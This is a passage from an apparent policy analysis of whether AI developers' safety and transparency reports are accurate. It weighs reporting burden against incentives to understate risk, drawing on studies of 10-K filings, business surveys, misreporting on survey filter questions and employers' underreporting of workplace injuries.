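Burden can also weaken the incentive to report accurately, because a long form lowers both the chance that outsiders will detect an omission and the chance of a fine after detection. Suppose a form has ten questions, and one asks for the highest virology score. A developer that writes "5" when its highest score was 60 will struggle to explain the error. If its report instead contains 300 results from dozens of tests and the 60 is missing, outsiders are less likely to notice. If they do notice, the developer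 can say that someone overlooked a row in a spreadsheet, a believable excuse because it may be true.

Unclear wording can have a similar effect. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied safeguards that its framework required for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that it could not. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. Whoever is right, ambiguity makes it easier for a developer to argue that it acted in good faith, and OpenAI wrote this framework itself.

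Incentives can also make a report flattering when the errors come from the burden of reporting and no one intends to deceive. Suppose that tired employees make ten random errors, five that make the model look safer than it is and five that make it look more dangerous. Their managers find the alarming numbers surprising, ask for a second look and correct four of the five errors. They are pleased with the reassuring numbers and catch only one of the five errors there. Four of the five remaining errors favour the developer.

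### What each view predicts

| | If burden causes most errors | If incentives cause most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | About as many errors hurt the developer as help it | Most errors help the developer |
| Location | Tedious fields, such as long lists and repeated questions | Sensitive fields, such as dangerous abilities and incidents |
| Effect of a shorter form | Fewer errors | Little change |
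| Effect of a higher chance of detection | Some improvement, if the company gives staff more time | Large improvement |

Suppose auditors find 20 wrong numbers in a developer's reports and 17 of them favour the developer. If each error were equally likely to favour the developer or count against it, at least 17 would favour it in only about one in 800 such audits. The auditors could reasonably conclude that something other than carelessness was involved, but not that anyone had lied, because managers who recheck only the alarming numbers can produce the same pattern.

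Missing information is harder to interpret, because incidents that an overworked employee simply forgets to log also tend to make the company look safer. But a careless developer should sometimes forget harmless items, such as the languages a model supports, as well as damaging test results. If the harmless items are always complete and the damaging ones are often missing, incentives are the more likely explanation.

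Auditors also have to decide in advance which direction of error favours the developer. A company that wants to reassure a regulator benefits from a low score on a hacking test, but one that wants to sell a cybersecurity product may benefit from a high one. If auditors decide only after seeing the errors, they can make almost any mistake look self-serving.

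## The case for detailed and repeated questions

Auditors can count errors only in statements specific enough to be wrong. The the statement "We tested the model for biological risk" is true whether the developer asked 100 virology questions or three, tested the released model or last year's, and got a reassuring result or an alarming one. People who favour detailed forms argue that a short report is often accurate only because it contains few claims that anyone could contradict. A longer report will probably contain more errors, but outsiders have a better chance of finding them.

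### Turning a vague sentence into a verifiable claim

Suppose the developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on the virology test. It could replace the vague sentence with this:

> We gave version 2.1 of the model, with its refusals switched off, 100 multiple-choice questions about why virus experiments fail. It answered 60 correctly (95% confidence interval: 50 to 69). Our framework requires extra safeguards at 50 or above.

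Each added detail lets an outsider catch a different error. The confidence interval, for example, shows how much the score might have changed if the developer had picked other questions of the same kind.

| Added detail | An error it could expose |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer released version 2.3, which it had trained further after the test |
| Threshold | The framework had a threshold of 40 until the developer saw the score |
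| Method | The developer presents a score of 5 as the model's full ability, but left the refusals on |
| Sample size | The developer reports 61% on 40 questions, which is impossible: 24 correct answers make 60% and 25 make 62.5% |
| Result | The developer gave the EU's AI Office a different score for the same test |
| Uncertainty | The developer calls a new version safer because it scored 55 instead of 60, a gap that chance could easily produce |

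An outsider can catch some of these errors with a calculator or an old copy of the framework. Confirming that the model answered 60 questions correctly is harder, because only a regulator or a trusted evaluator is likely to get access to both the questions and a version of the model with refusals turned off. A developer that invents a score and repeats it consistently could pass every check the public can make.

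The detailed claim also gives the developer six chances to make a mistake. If each detail has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 17% of such claims will contain at least one error, while the vague sentence will almost never be false. An auditor who only counted errors per report would rate a developer that made vague claims as more accurate.

Readers may need still more context. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators also describe who ran a test, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. In *From Claim to Check*,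 Chaudhury found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of 61 public claims by AI developers.

Staufer and colleagues graded reports on openness, so a report could earn full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the test and explaining why. This admission wouldn't improve the test, but readers would know to trust the test less.

### When a second answer helps

Repeating a question can expose errors too, if the answers are independent. Suppose a developer must state on two forms whether it tested its model with the refusals off. Two employees answer separately from different records, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. There is an 18% chance (2 × 10% × 90%) that exactly one is wrong and the answers conflict, and a 1% chance (10% × 10%) that both are wrong and the answers agree. If the second employee copies the first answer, the two always agree, even when the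 first is wrong.

| | Independent answers | Second answer copied |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 90% |
| They disagree | 18% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 10% |

Copying produces more pairs with no errors, but when the copied answers are wrong, no disagreement reveals it. Someone who compares independent answers and settles every disagreement correctly will miss only 1%. Repetition works even better for numbers, because two wrong yes-or-no answers always match, while two people who separately misread a score will seldom arrive at the same wrong figure.

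Willimack and Nichols found that companies tend to consult their old answers, so real answers usually fall somewhere between the two columns. If half of developers copied and half answered independently, both answers would be wrong in 5.5% of cases and would disagree in 9%. Two employees who ask the same evaluator are also effectively copying. Repetition is better at catching mistakes than lies, because a manager who wants to hide a result can make sure everyone gives the same false answer.

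A regulator could make copying harder by asking for related facts instead of the same one twice. If a form asks for the number of questions, the number answered correctly and the percentage, and an employee pastes in last quarter's percentage, it probably won't match the new counts. But someone has to check for the mismatch, and the public can't compare California's summaries with the system card because the summaries are confidential.

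### What companies added to their annual reports

AI developers' safety reports are too recent to show how decades of growth would affect them. American public companies offer a longer record because they file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 of these reports, filed by 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000.

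Some of the growth was repetition. The median number of words in sentences repeated within a report rose from 800 to almost 3,300. This increase was less than a tenth of the added text, but Dyer and colleagues counted only word-for-word repeats and so probably missed many others. Boilerplate, or stock phrasing common to many companies, roughly tripled, and so did text carried over from the company's previous report. Companies also gave fewer specific names, places, dates and figures per thousand words.

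Some of the added text was informative, however. The average report had about 19 informative numbers per thousand words, and after allowing for differences between companies, this density fell by about 0.32 a year. If the decline was steady, it went from roughly 21 in 1996 to 16 in 2013. A typical report would then have gone from about 490 numbers to 800, an increase of some 60%, but readers would have had to read more than twice as many words to find them.

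To find out why the reports grew, Dyer and colleagues used software that sorted the text into 150 topics by detecting which words tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth: changes in the value of assets, internal controls, and the risks companies faced. Each topic grew sharply when a new rule on it took effect. Companies' size, complexity and losses helped explain why some reports were longer than others, but not why reports in general kept growing.

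Companies for which the new rules probably mattered less also wrote more, and their text was often especially generic and lacking in numbers. They tailored the text about asset values somewhat better. The rule on risks is the closest parallel to AI safety reporting because it also requires companies to describe in prose what might go wrong. A developer with little to report about a required topic may likewise fill a page with generalities.

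Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, urged caution in drawing strong conclusions from any one of these findings. Dyer and colleagues call their results descriptive. They measured wording and did not check the companies' statements against what had happened, so their work cannot show whether longer reports were less accurate.

### Whether managers repeat things to hide bad news

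Regulators decide which topics a company must cover, but managers choose how much to write about them. In *Why are 10-K Filings So Long?*, Cazier and Pfeiffer (2016) tried to separate the reasons for differences in length. Redundancy and business complexity explained roughly equal shares, but the largest share was unexplained. They attribute a substantial amount of the length to managers' discretion. That is plausible, but the unexplained share also includes the effects of anything they did not measure, such as how cautious a company's lawyers are.

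In a second paper, from 2017, Cazier and Pfeiffer examined repetition in 63,695 annual reports from 1994 to 2013. According to *Repetitive disclosures in the MD&A* (Li, 2019), they concluded that managers used repetition to make the reports harder to interpret. If so, repetition comes partly from companies' incentives to hide bad news, and a limit on length would not remove those incentives.

Li came to a more favourable view of repetition after using plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of management's discussion of the year repeated the notes to the audited accounts in reports from 1995 to 2013. Managers repeated more when the company had a new chief executive, had issued shares, had a lot of new material in the notes or had missed the previous year's earnings benchmark. A manager might repeat a missed benchmark to obscure it or to make sure that investors noticed it, but the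 reason to hide a new chief executive is less obvious.

Share prices also moved more in the three days after a company filed a more repetitive report. Li found this only where large institutions held relatively few of the shares, and found no link between repetition and changes in analysts' forecasts. Repetition may therefore help individual investors more than professionals. But a price movement shows only that investors reacted, and they can react as strongly to a misleading statement as to a true one.

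The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because managers can repeat a fact for different reasons and researchers can't observe the reason directly. *Discussion of: 10-K Disclosure Repetition and Managerial Reporting Incentives* (2017), a published response to Cazier and Pfeiffer, calls the research on textual features such as repetition largely descriptive, with little attention to cause and effect.

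In the well-known paper *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had ChatGPT summarise company disclosures, proposed a measure of "bloat" and reported that bloated disclosures were associated with less efficient share prices. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them tried to replicate the key results and could not. Bloat may still harm investors, but the paper is no longer evidence that it does.

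### Longer voluntary reports

Newer research covers sustainability reports, which, like AI system cards, companies started publishing voluntarily and with wide freedom over what to include. *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Hajin Kim, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 15,000 documents that over 2,100 American companies issued between 1998 and 2023. The reports became much longer, but also less specific and more promotional. They gave less quantitative evidence, although companies added tables and figures.

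Newcomers with thin reports account for part of this. But the text also became less specific and less quantitative at companies that had been reporting for years, so practice did little to improve it. Companies that adopted a voluntary reporting framework didn't consistently write better reports either. Those that adopted the GRI framework, for example, added tables but gave fewer numbers relative to the amount of text. Kim cautions that these are associations, and that companies that adopt a framework may already differ from those that don't.

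Kim suggests that companies moved quickly on clear-cut matters, such as whether to publish a report, because outsiders could easily see who had not. They stalled on how specific or frank to be, where people agreed less about what a good report should contain. A longer system card is therefore not automatically more informative. A developer asked to "describe its testing" can add ten pages without adding any facts that outsiders could check, but if the form has a box for the model version, they can immediately see whether it is empty.

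### Whether readers notice what the report contains

A developer can report the virology score of 60 accurately on page 180 and still leave most readers unaware of it. Extra length can make a report more accurate but harder for readers to understand. Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, explain that when reports take a lot of effort to find and analyse, investors choose whether learning from them is worth it.

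In experiments, Brown, Gale and Grant (2022) found that investors processed a piece of information more when the filing repeated it (*How Do Disclosure Repetition and Interactivity Influence Investors’ Judgments?*). An earlier version of the study, *Repetition, Interactivity, and Investors’ Processing of Firm Disclosures*, found that repetition in less interactive documents made investors worse at processing everything else. Giving readers more control over what the document displayed reduced this harm. A developer that mentions its successful safeguards in five places and a failed one only once could therefore mislead people without writing anything false.

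Detail can also impress people more than it should. In an experiment by Demek, nonprofessional investors read about risk oversight at two companies whose practices were the same. More detailed descriptions made them think better of how the board and managers handled risk. Those investors could not check the details. A specialist who can may benefit more from them. Dyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts assessed companies' risks better when the companies described those risks more specifically.

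Even investors with money at stake miss things in long documents. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared successive quarterly and annual filings by American companies from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their wording later had worse share returns than those that mostly repeated it. An investor who bet against the first group and bought the second could have earned up to 1.88% a month beyond what standard measures of risk would predict. Share prices were slow to reflect the new wording, even though it was public.

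That finding complicates the complaint about copied text, since companies that reused their wording did better, perhaps because they had less bad news to add. It also suggests a use for repetitive reports. If a developer writes in three quarterly summaries that only 20 researchers can use its model without refusals, then drops the sentence from the fourth, an official who compares the files by computer can spot the change in seconds and ask why.

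## What surveys show about burden and wrong answers

It matters whether people who find a form burdensome leave answers out or get them wrong. An official who notices that a sentence has disappeared can ask why, but has no reason to question a wrong number that looks normal. Survey researchers call a blank in an otherwise completed form "item nonresponse." They know much less about wrong answers than about blanks, because they can count blanks easily but need something to compare answers with to find the wrong ones.

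### The Bank of Italy's surveys

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from establishment surveys, which employees answer on behalf of a business, usually from its records. The Bank of Italy has run such surveys for about 50 years. *An Overview of the Banca d'Italia Business Surveys* (Bartiloro, 2017) describes a spring survey of 4,500 firms about investment, turnover and employment, and a simpler one each autumn. Participation is voluntary, and 70% to 80% of firms take part. Of the 6,289 firms that answered at least once over three years, 2,778 answered all six surveys.

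In 2016, 36% of firms called the burden of the spring survey high or excessive. On a scale from 1 to 10, these firms rated the number of questions at 7.4 and their difficulty at 4.3. Firms that called the burden low or medium gave ratings of 4.6 and 2.8.

Marco Bottone, Lucia Modugno and Andrea Neri, researchers at the Bank, examined whether burdened firms also gave worse answers by comparing measures of actual and perceived burden with several signs of data quality. In the journal version of *Response Burden and Data Quality in Business Surveys*, published in December 2021, they report that perceived burden rose with actual burden but also had other causes. Firms that felt the survey took more effort were more likely to drop out or to skip important questions, such as how much they expected to invest. But the researchers found no significant effect on the quality of firms' turnover and investment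 figures.

They had reached a more worrying conclusion in the 2018 working paper, where they wrote that firms with a high perceived burden tended to give inaccurate figures and to choose the first plausible answer when a question was complex. They repeated the finding about inaccurate figures in the abstract for a conference talk in June 2019. They submitted the article that August, and the journal accepted it in March 2021, so they probably changed the conclusion while preparing or revising the article, perhaps because a stricter test weakened the result.

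The journal version is safer to rely on because it is later and peer-reviewed. It doesn't prove that burden has no effect on the accuracy of figures, since a small loss could easily go unnoticed among firms whose turnover varies enormously. But anyone who cites the working paper as evidence that burden makes businesses report wrong numbers is relying on a finding its authors no longer report.

Burden might affect forecasts more than current figures for several reasons. An employee can look up a firm's turnover in its accounts, but has to estimate next year's investment. The Bank also treats current figures as compulsory for firms that take part and forecasts as optional, so a tired employee can skip a forecast more easily than the turnover question. Bank staff also check the answers and look for outliers, so they may correct some wrong figures before researchers analyse them.

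Most firms apparently coped with the questionnaire, but a minority left more and more of it blank. Bartiloro reports that the median firm answered 80% of the questionnaire in 1998 and 83% in 2016. At the tenth percentile, where nine-tenths of firms answered more, the share fell from 63% to 40%. Blanks were more common when the questionnaire was longer, even after allowing for the economic cycle.

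Missing answers can also make a survey's results wrong, even when every answer given is accurate. *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Sampling Bias in a Business Panel Survey* (2019), which examined the same spring survey, found that firms with good results were easier to enrol. Suppose five firms grew by 10% and five shrank by 10%, so average growth was zero. If two of the shrinking firms refuse to answer, average growth among the remaining eight is 2.5%. Similarly, if AI developers with poor practices decline the voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire, the published answers will make the industry look more careful than it is.

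### Late forms and tidy forms in the Netherlands

Giesen and Hak found many errors in ten completed forms from the compulsory Dutch survey of business finances. In *Exploring Causes and Effects of Perceived Response Burden*, Giesen drew on telephone interviews with 2,210 people who had filled in the same survey. Of these, 56% said it was a lot of work and 25% said it was difficult.

Among respondents who rated the statistics office below 6 out of 10, 43% found the form difficult, compared with 19% of those who rated it 7 or more. Dissatisfied respondents reported more burden even after Giesen allowed for the time they spent on the form. Giesen thinks people's opinion of the office affects how burdensome the form feels, but acknowledges that a bad experience with the form could also lower their opinion of the office.

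Giesen found that people who felt burdened were more likely to return the form late. Of those who found the form difficult, 23% returned it on time, compared with 36% of the others. The number of items on the form was not significantly related to lateness. Giesen did not test accuracy, and late forms are not necessarily less accurate.

Giesen and Burger (2013), in *Measuring and Understanding Response Quality in the Structural Business Survey Questionnaires*, looked more closely at the answers themselves. About 28,000 businesses in the industries they studied responded each year from 2003 to 2007, and the researchers looked for three signs of carelessness:

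- blanks in five fields that should apply to every business, such as total income
- contradictions, such as more full-time-equivalent staff than people
- large sums under "other costs", where an employee who knows the total but doesn't want to break it down can put the remainder

Among more than 2,700 respondents, those who called the form a lot of work left slightly fewer blanks and contradicted themselves slightly less often, though not in every group of businesses. On the newer version of the form, they used "other costs" no differently from other respondents.

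That is the opposite of what the burden view predicts, but differences in how carefully people work could explain it. An employee who spends six hours looking up every figure will call the form a lot of work, and one who guesses for 40 minutes may not. Conscientious people could then report the most burden and give the best answers, even if the burden itself does some harm. Giesen and Burger warn against drawing firm causal conclusions from their data.

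Their measures also left little room for differences, because businesses filled in the three financial fields 94% to 99% of the time and passed most of the consistency checks at least 90% of the time. The checks also can't detect wrong figures that add up. Giesen and Hak's interviews were a much better test, but they would be hard to carry out with a sample of 28,000.

In 2006 the statistics office introduced a shorter form with a new layout. More businesses gave the number of people working there, but the share of these businesses that also gave full-time equivalents fell from 95% to 75%. Giesen and Burger suggest that the position of the boxes on the paper form, and automatic addition on the electronic one, may explain the changes.

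### Saying "no" to avoid more questions

Experiments can separate careful people from burdensome forms, because researchers decide at random who gets which form. The clearest results concern filter questions, whose answers decide whether follow-up questions appear. Researchers can arrange these questions in two ways:

| Interleaved form | Grouped form |
|---|---|
| Did you buy shoes in the last three months? | Did you buy shoes in the last three months? |
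| *If yes:* What did they cost? Which month was it? Who were they for? | Did you buy a coat? |
| Did you buy a coat? | Did you buy trousers? |
| *If yes:* What did it cost? Which month was it? Who was it for? | *For each yes:* What did it cost? Which month was it? Who was it for? |
| Did you buy trousers? | |
| *If yes:* What did they cost? Which month was it? Who were they for? | |

Both forms contain the same questions, but people who answer the interleaved form soon learn that each "yes" leads to three more questions. By the time they reach the question about the coat, they can avoid the follow-ups by saying "no". People who answer the grouped form have already given their yes-or-no answers before they find out about the follow-ups. Giving a wrong answer to avoid further questions is called motivated misreporting.

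The following experiments found that more people say "yes" on grouped forms. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) reports the first four, and *Underreporting of Purchases in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* (Eckman) reports the last.

| Experiment | Method | People | "Yes" on grouped form | "Yes" on interleaved form | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
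| Germany, 2011 | Telephone | 1,200 | 42.4% | 37.9% | 4.5 |
| Netherlands, April 2012 | Web | 3,767 | 42.9% | 36.6% | 6.3 |
| Netherlands, May 2012 | Web | 3,601 | 43.3% | 35.6% | 7.7 |
| United States, 2013 | Face to face | 304 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 3.3 |
| United States, 2019 | Web | 2,198 | 42.9% | 36.8% | 6.1 |

The gap in the small face-to-face experiment could be due to chance. If the format made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in 15. Bach and colleagues suggest that people may also answer more honestly when an interviewer is in the room.

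A gap alone doesn't show which form is more accurate. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer asks, so the grouped form might collect false "yes" answers instead of preventing false "no" answers. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) therefore compared answers in the German experiment with administrative records. Labour-market records can show whether someone held a part-time job, for example, but not whether they bought shoes.

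The comparison strongly supported motivated misreporting and gave less support to the idea that people were being agreeable. Eckman and colleagues call it the first clear evidence that grouped filter questions produce more accurate answers. If they are right, the 4.5-point gap in Germany means that people given the interleaved form withheld about one "yes" in nine. But they also found that people did not always underreport.

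### Missing purchases in an official survey

The US Consumer Expenditure Interview Survey is demanding. The first interview typically lasts 75 minutes and includes many interleaved questions about what a household has bought. The government uses the answers to calculate inflation, so unreported purchases could affect the inflation figures.

Eckman could not experiment within the official survey because of its cost and the importance of its data, so she used the 2019 web experiment, which copied 16 of the survey's filter questions on utilities, clothing and insurance. Eckman estimated from the results how much more often people of a given age, income, housing and so on said "yes" when the questions were grouped. Twelve statistical models then predicted how 932 households in the official survey would have answered if their questions had been grouped.

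The households said "yes" to 33.8% of the filter questions. The combined models predicted 38.7%, a difference of 4.9 percentage points, which suggests that about one purchase in eight went unreported. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 9.1 points. The gap was about 10 points for clothing and 4 for insurance, with no clear gap for utilities. Eckman thinks utilities may differ because interviewers usually ask about them first, before people have learned that a "yes" leads to more questions.

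The web volunteers differed considerably from the official sample. About half were under 35, compared with 12% of the official sample. Eckman adjusted for age and many other characteristics, but had to assume that no other relevant differences remained, which nobody can test. The estimate covers only whether people mentioned an item, so it doesn't show how much spending the survey missed.

People don't necessarily prefer the survey format that makes their answers more accurate. Eckman cites interviews in which people who tried questions from the survey preferred the interleaved format because they could think about one item at a time. A statistics office that chose the format people found less burdensome might therefore get worse answers.

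### Whether people get worse as a form goes on

Eckman's web experiment also put its three sections in random order to test whether a question's position affected the answers. People said "yes" 3.9% less often in the second section than in the first, and 5.5% less often in the third. Because any topic could come last, a dull topic such as insurance can't explain the decline.

Tiredness probably can't explain all of it either, because the median person finished in less than 11 minutes. Learning is a better explanation. Even people with grouped questions found out at the end of the first section that answering "yes" led to follow-up questions, and they could use that knowledge in the next section.

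People seem to put less effort into longer questionnaires. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied the order of the questions. Fewer people started and finished the survey when they expected it to take longer. On later questions, participants answered faster, wrote less and gave more uniform ratings. These are signs of satisficing (putting in just enough effort to get by), though quick answers can still be correct.

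Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017) tested measurement error more directly with an experiment in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*. They found strong evidence of more error when they asked the same questions late in the survey. Together with the filter experiments, this is better evidence that burden can make answers wrong than anything from the Italian or Dutch business surveys. However, it comes from members of the public, who have to rely mostly on memory and patience.

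### Practice and reluctance

The Consumer Expenditure Survey interviews each household four times, a few months apart. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* summarises an analysis of more than 10,000 people who completed all four interviews. The analysis found that the quality of their answers didn't decline and tended to improve, even though people can learn to avoid follow-up questions within minutes. A related study found that people became more likely to give exact amounts rather than rounded ones.

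Practice may help because people know what to expect and can keep their receipts. But the improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because people who agree to four long interviews are probably more cooperative than those who quit. And if the first interview already misses one purchase in eight, later interviews can still miss a lot without being any worse.

The Dutch web experiment also ran twice, and its design called for randomly assigning people to formats again in the second month (Eckman and Kreuter 2013, *Motivated Underreporting*). The gap between the two formats grew slightly, from 6.3 points to 7.7, but Bach and colleagues report no evidence that having taken part before made people less accurate.

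Bach and colleagues tested whether reluctant people were more likely to misreport. They used machine learning to estimate how likely each person had been to respond, then compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. Reluctant people might actually buy fewer shoes, which would lower their count of "yes" answers even if they reported accurately. The researchers therefore compared how much each group's "yes" answers differed between the two formats, because a real difference in shopping should appear equally in both.

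In the April survey in the Netherlands, for example, the gap was about 5.5 points among willing people and 7.2 among reluctant ones. That 1.7-point difference could be due to chance, as could the differences in the other three surveys. When the researchers compared only the most reluctant tenth of people with the least reluctant tenth, they found some evidence of extra misreporting in the two Dutch web surveys, but none in the German or American survey. They also note that the people who most want to avoid the work may refuse to take part, which leaves no record of how they would have answered.

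### What carries over to AI developers

Developers answer mostly from records, which should protect them from some of these errors. A policy employee can look up the virology score in a log, unlike a survey respondent trying to remember a coat. The Italian results suggest that burden does less damage to figures a company already has, such as turnover, than to answers that require thought, such as expected investment. In an AI report, the virology score is like the first kind, and an estimate of what the model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker is more like the second. If staff are short of time, the estimate is probably less reliable than the score.

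The Italian results are less reassuring about omissions. The Bank can see when a firm leaves expected investment blank, but a reader of one of California's summaries cannot tell that an employee has dropped a paragraph about a risky internal use.

A legal duty also changes who answers. Burdened Italian firms could drop out, and the most unwilling people in the filter experiments presumably did. Large developers must answer, so the state gets answers from companies that would have refused a voluntary survey. The compulsory Dutch survey is a closer comparison. Businesses that found it more burdensome tended to respond late, but they didn't make more visible errors. However, Dutch businesses had little reason to make their turnover look better to a statistics office, whereas a developer may have a strong reason to understate its risks.

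AI rules also contain filter questions. Answering "yes" to "Was this a critical safety incident?" means writing a report and perhaps a series of updates. Answering "yes" to "Is this model substantially modified?" means writing a new transparency report. A busy employee classifying a borderline case has a much stronger motive to say "no" than a survey respondent who wants to skip three follow-up questions about a coat.

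Grouping these questions would probably help less than it does in experiments. A grouped form works because people don't yet know how much extra work a "yes" will bring, but a developer's lawyers have read the rules and its staff have filed reports before. On the other hand, a developer that falsely answers "no" risks a fine, and an engineer or a victim may know that the incident happened, whereas a shopper who falsely denies buying a coat risks nothing. Nobody has run an experiment in which companies face both the extra work and the risk of exposure, so the size of the effect on developers is unknown.

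Shortcuts of this kind also make it harder to distinguish errors caused by burden from concealment. Suppose that a developer's staff classify 100 events, of which 20 are reportable. If they make random mistakes in 5% of cases, they will on average miss one reportable event and report four events unnecessarily. If they instead answer "no" to avoid paperwork, they will miss some reportable events and report none unnecessarily. All the errors will then make the company look safer, even though the staff only wanted to save time. Auditors therefore can't assume that errors caused by burden will include unnecessary reports as well as missed events.

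Comparing damaging omissions with harmless ones can still help, but only if both kinds of event would have required about as much paperwork.

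## Why employers leave injuries out of safety reports

American employers have reported workplace injuries to the government for decades, and researchers have checked the reports from Washington State against a second set of records. This makes injury reporting the closest tested parallel to AI developers reporting their own incidents.

The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics collects the reports through its yearly Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII), which covers about 230,000 workplaces. Employers must answer if the Bureau selects them, but they face no penalty for wrong answers. The survey takes only 24 minutes on average (Wuellner and Bonauto, 2014, *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*).

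### From the accident to the survey

Suppose a warehouse worker hurts a shoulder on Monday, stays home for two days on a doctor's advice and then does light work for ten more. The worker tells a supervisor, who sends an accident form to whoever keeps the company's injury log. The recordkeeper must apply the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. An injury belongs on the log if it causes unconsciousness, missed work, restricted duties or a transfer, or if it needs more than first aid.

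The recordkeeper has seven days to log the injury and must classify it by its most serious outcome. The shoulder injury is a "days away" case because the worker missed at least one day after the accident, even though the light work lasted longer. After the year ends, the employer copies the log's totals into the survey and describes each days-away case, including the worker's name and the date of the injury.

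An injury can be left out of the record at any of these steps. The first is the worker's own report, and *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that many workers face obstacles to making one. One Washington employer believed that a worker had not reported an injury because the company required a drug test after each one.

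The recordkeeper may also think that somebody else is responsible for recording an injury. In *Employer Interviews*, Phipps and Moore describe visits to 26 employers around Washington, D.C., most of them large and experienced. Nineteen used temporary workers from agencies, and ten of those employers would leave these workers' injuries off the log. They mostly assumed that the agency recorded the injuries, but OSHA requires the company that supervises the workers day to day to do it.

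If the recordkeeper misclassifies the shoulder injury as light duty because the worker spent ten days on light duty and only two off work, the injury still counts towards the employer's total, but the Bureau never receives the details.

### Matching the survey to compensation claims

Workers' compensation insurance pays for treatment and lost wages after an injury at work. In most states the employer usually files the claim. In Washington the worker and a doctor start it, and the state notifies the employer, so a claim can exist even if the employer never logged the injury.

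Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported Workers' Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries*, used workers' compensation claims to check the surveys from 2003 to 2011. They identified each surveyed employer's workers from unemployment insurance records and pulled 631,148 claims that might be relevant. They then searched the survey for the same injuries by the worker's name, date of birth and date of injury. They started with strict matches, gradually allowed larger differences, and reviewed the possible matches by hand.

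The researchers removed most of the claims because they did not belong in the survey's detailed section. In these claims, the worker had missed no work, had worked at a different site or had first missed work after the survey year. Employers had reported 66% of the remaining 55,745 claims to the survey, or an estimated 70% after the results were weighted to represent employers across the state. Of the survey's cases involving days away from work, 96% matched a compensation claim, so employers rarely reported an injury without a claim.

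The 70% figure depends heavily on the method. An earlier study put Washington's figure at 57%, and Wuellner and colleagues think theirs is higher because they could identify the right workers and sites more accurately. Neither record includes injuries workers never reported to anyone, so the survey's true coverage could be lower than 70%.

The share of claims that employers reported could also be higher than 70%, because some of the missing claims may not have belonged in the survey. Researchers later asked employers about 171 missing claims, and the answers made it doubtful that 60 of them, or 35%, were reportable. If the same were true of all missing claims, about 10.5 of the 30 missing from every 100 would not count, and employers would have reported 70 of the remaining 89.5, or 78%. But the 171 claims were not a representative sample, and some employers may have been wrong about the rules.

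### How employers explained the omissions

In the earlier of two interview studies, Wuellner and Bonauto analysed interviews with 110 Washington employers that had answered the 2008 survey. Forty-two had left out at least one eligible claim. Ninety percent of all the employers broke at least one of the recordkeeping rules the interviewers asked about, but those that broke a given rule were no more likely to have left out claims than those that followed it.

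One reason may be that some mistakes add cases instead of removing them. Sixteen of the 68 complete reporters logged every injury that led to a medical visit, which is more than OSHA requires. Only two of the 42 under-reporters did this.

Incentives were more clearly linked to omissions. Of the 23 employers that used injury numbers to judge the performance of supervisors or of the person who answered the survey, 14 (61%) had left out claims, compared with 28 of the other 86 (33%). Omissions were also more common at workplaces with several shifts, perhaps because the recordkeeper was absent during some of the accidents.

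Wuellner and Bonauto did not adjust these comparisons for other differences between employers. A company that formally measures its supervisors' performance may be larger and so have more injuries to miss. The researchers also found no significant link between omissions and safety prizes for workers, but prizes might also stop workers from filing compensation claims, and those injuries would then be missing from both records.

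In the second study, *SOII Undercount Research*, Rappin, Wuellner and colleagues (2014) identified 695 claims missing from the 2012 survey and interviewed 103 employers about 171 of them. The interviewer named the worker, described the injury and asked why it was not in the survey.

The researchers traced 78 of the omissions to an inaccurate log and 25 to mistakes in answering the survey. Another 60 were the doubtful cases, such as a worker who missed no work until after leaving the company. The employers could not give enough information to classify the other eight.

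These employers had logged at least 96 of the 171 injuries in some form, 46 of them as restricted duty or a job transfer. That makes it less likely that they were simply hiding injuries, although a company that wants to look safe also benefits from making a serious injury look minor.

In a later article on the same interviews, Rappin, Wuellner and Bonauto (2016), in *Employer Reasons for Failing to Report Eligible Workers’ Compensation Claims*, list 44 reasons for the omissions. They fall roughly into five groups:

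| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Confusion over the rules | The company kept paying an injured worker's full salary, so the recordkeeper did not log any days away |
| Poor records | Two workers with the same surname had similar injuries within a week, and the recordkeeper thought the second was already on the log |
| Late information | The recordkeeper waited for the worker to return before entering the days missed, so the box was still blank at survey time |
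| Effort | An employee at a company with no log picked "a couple of injuries" from its accident reports |
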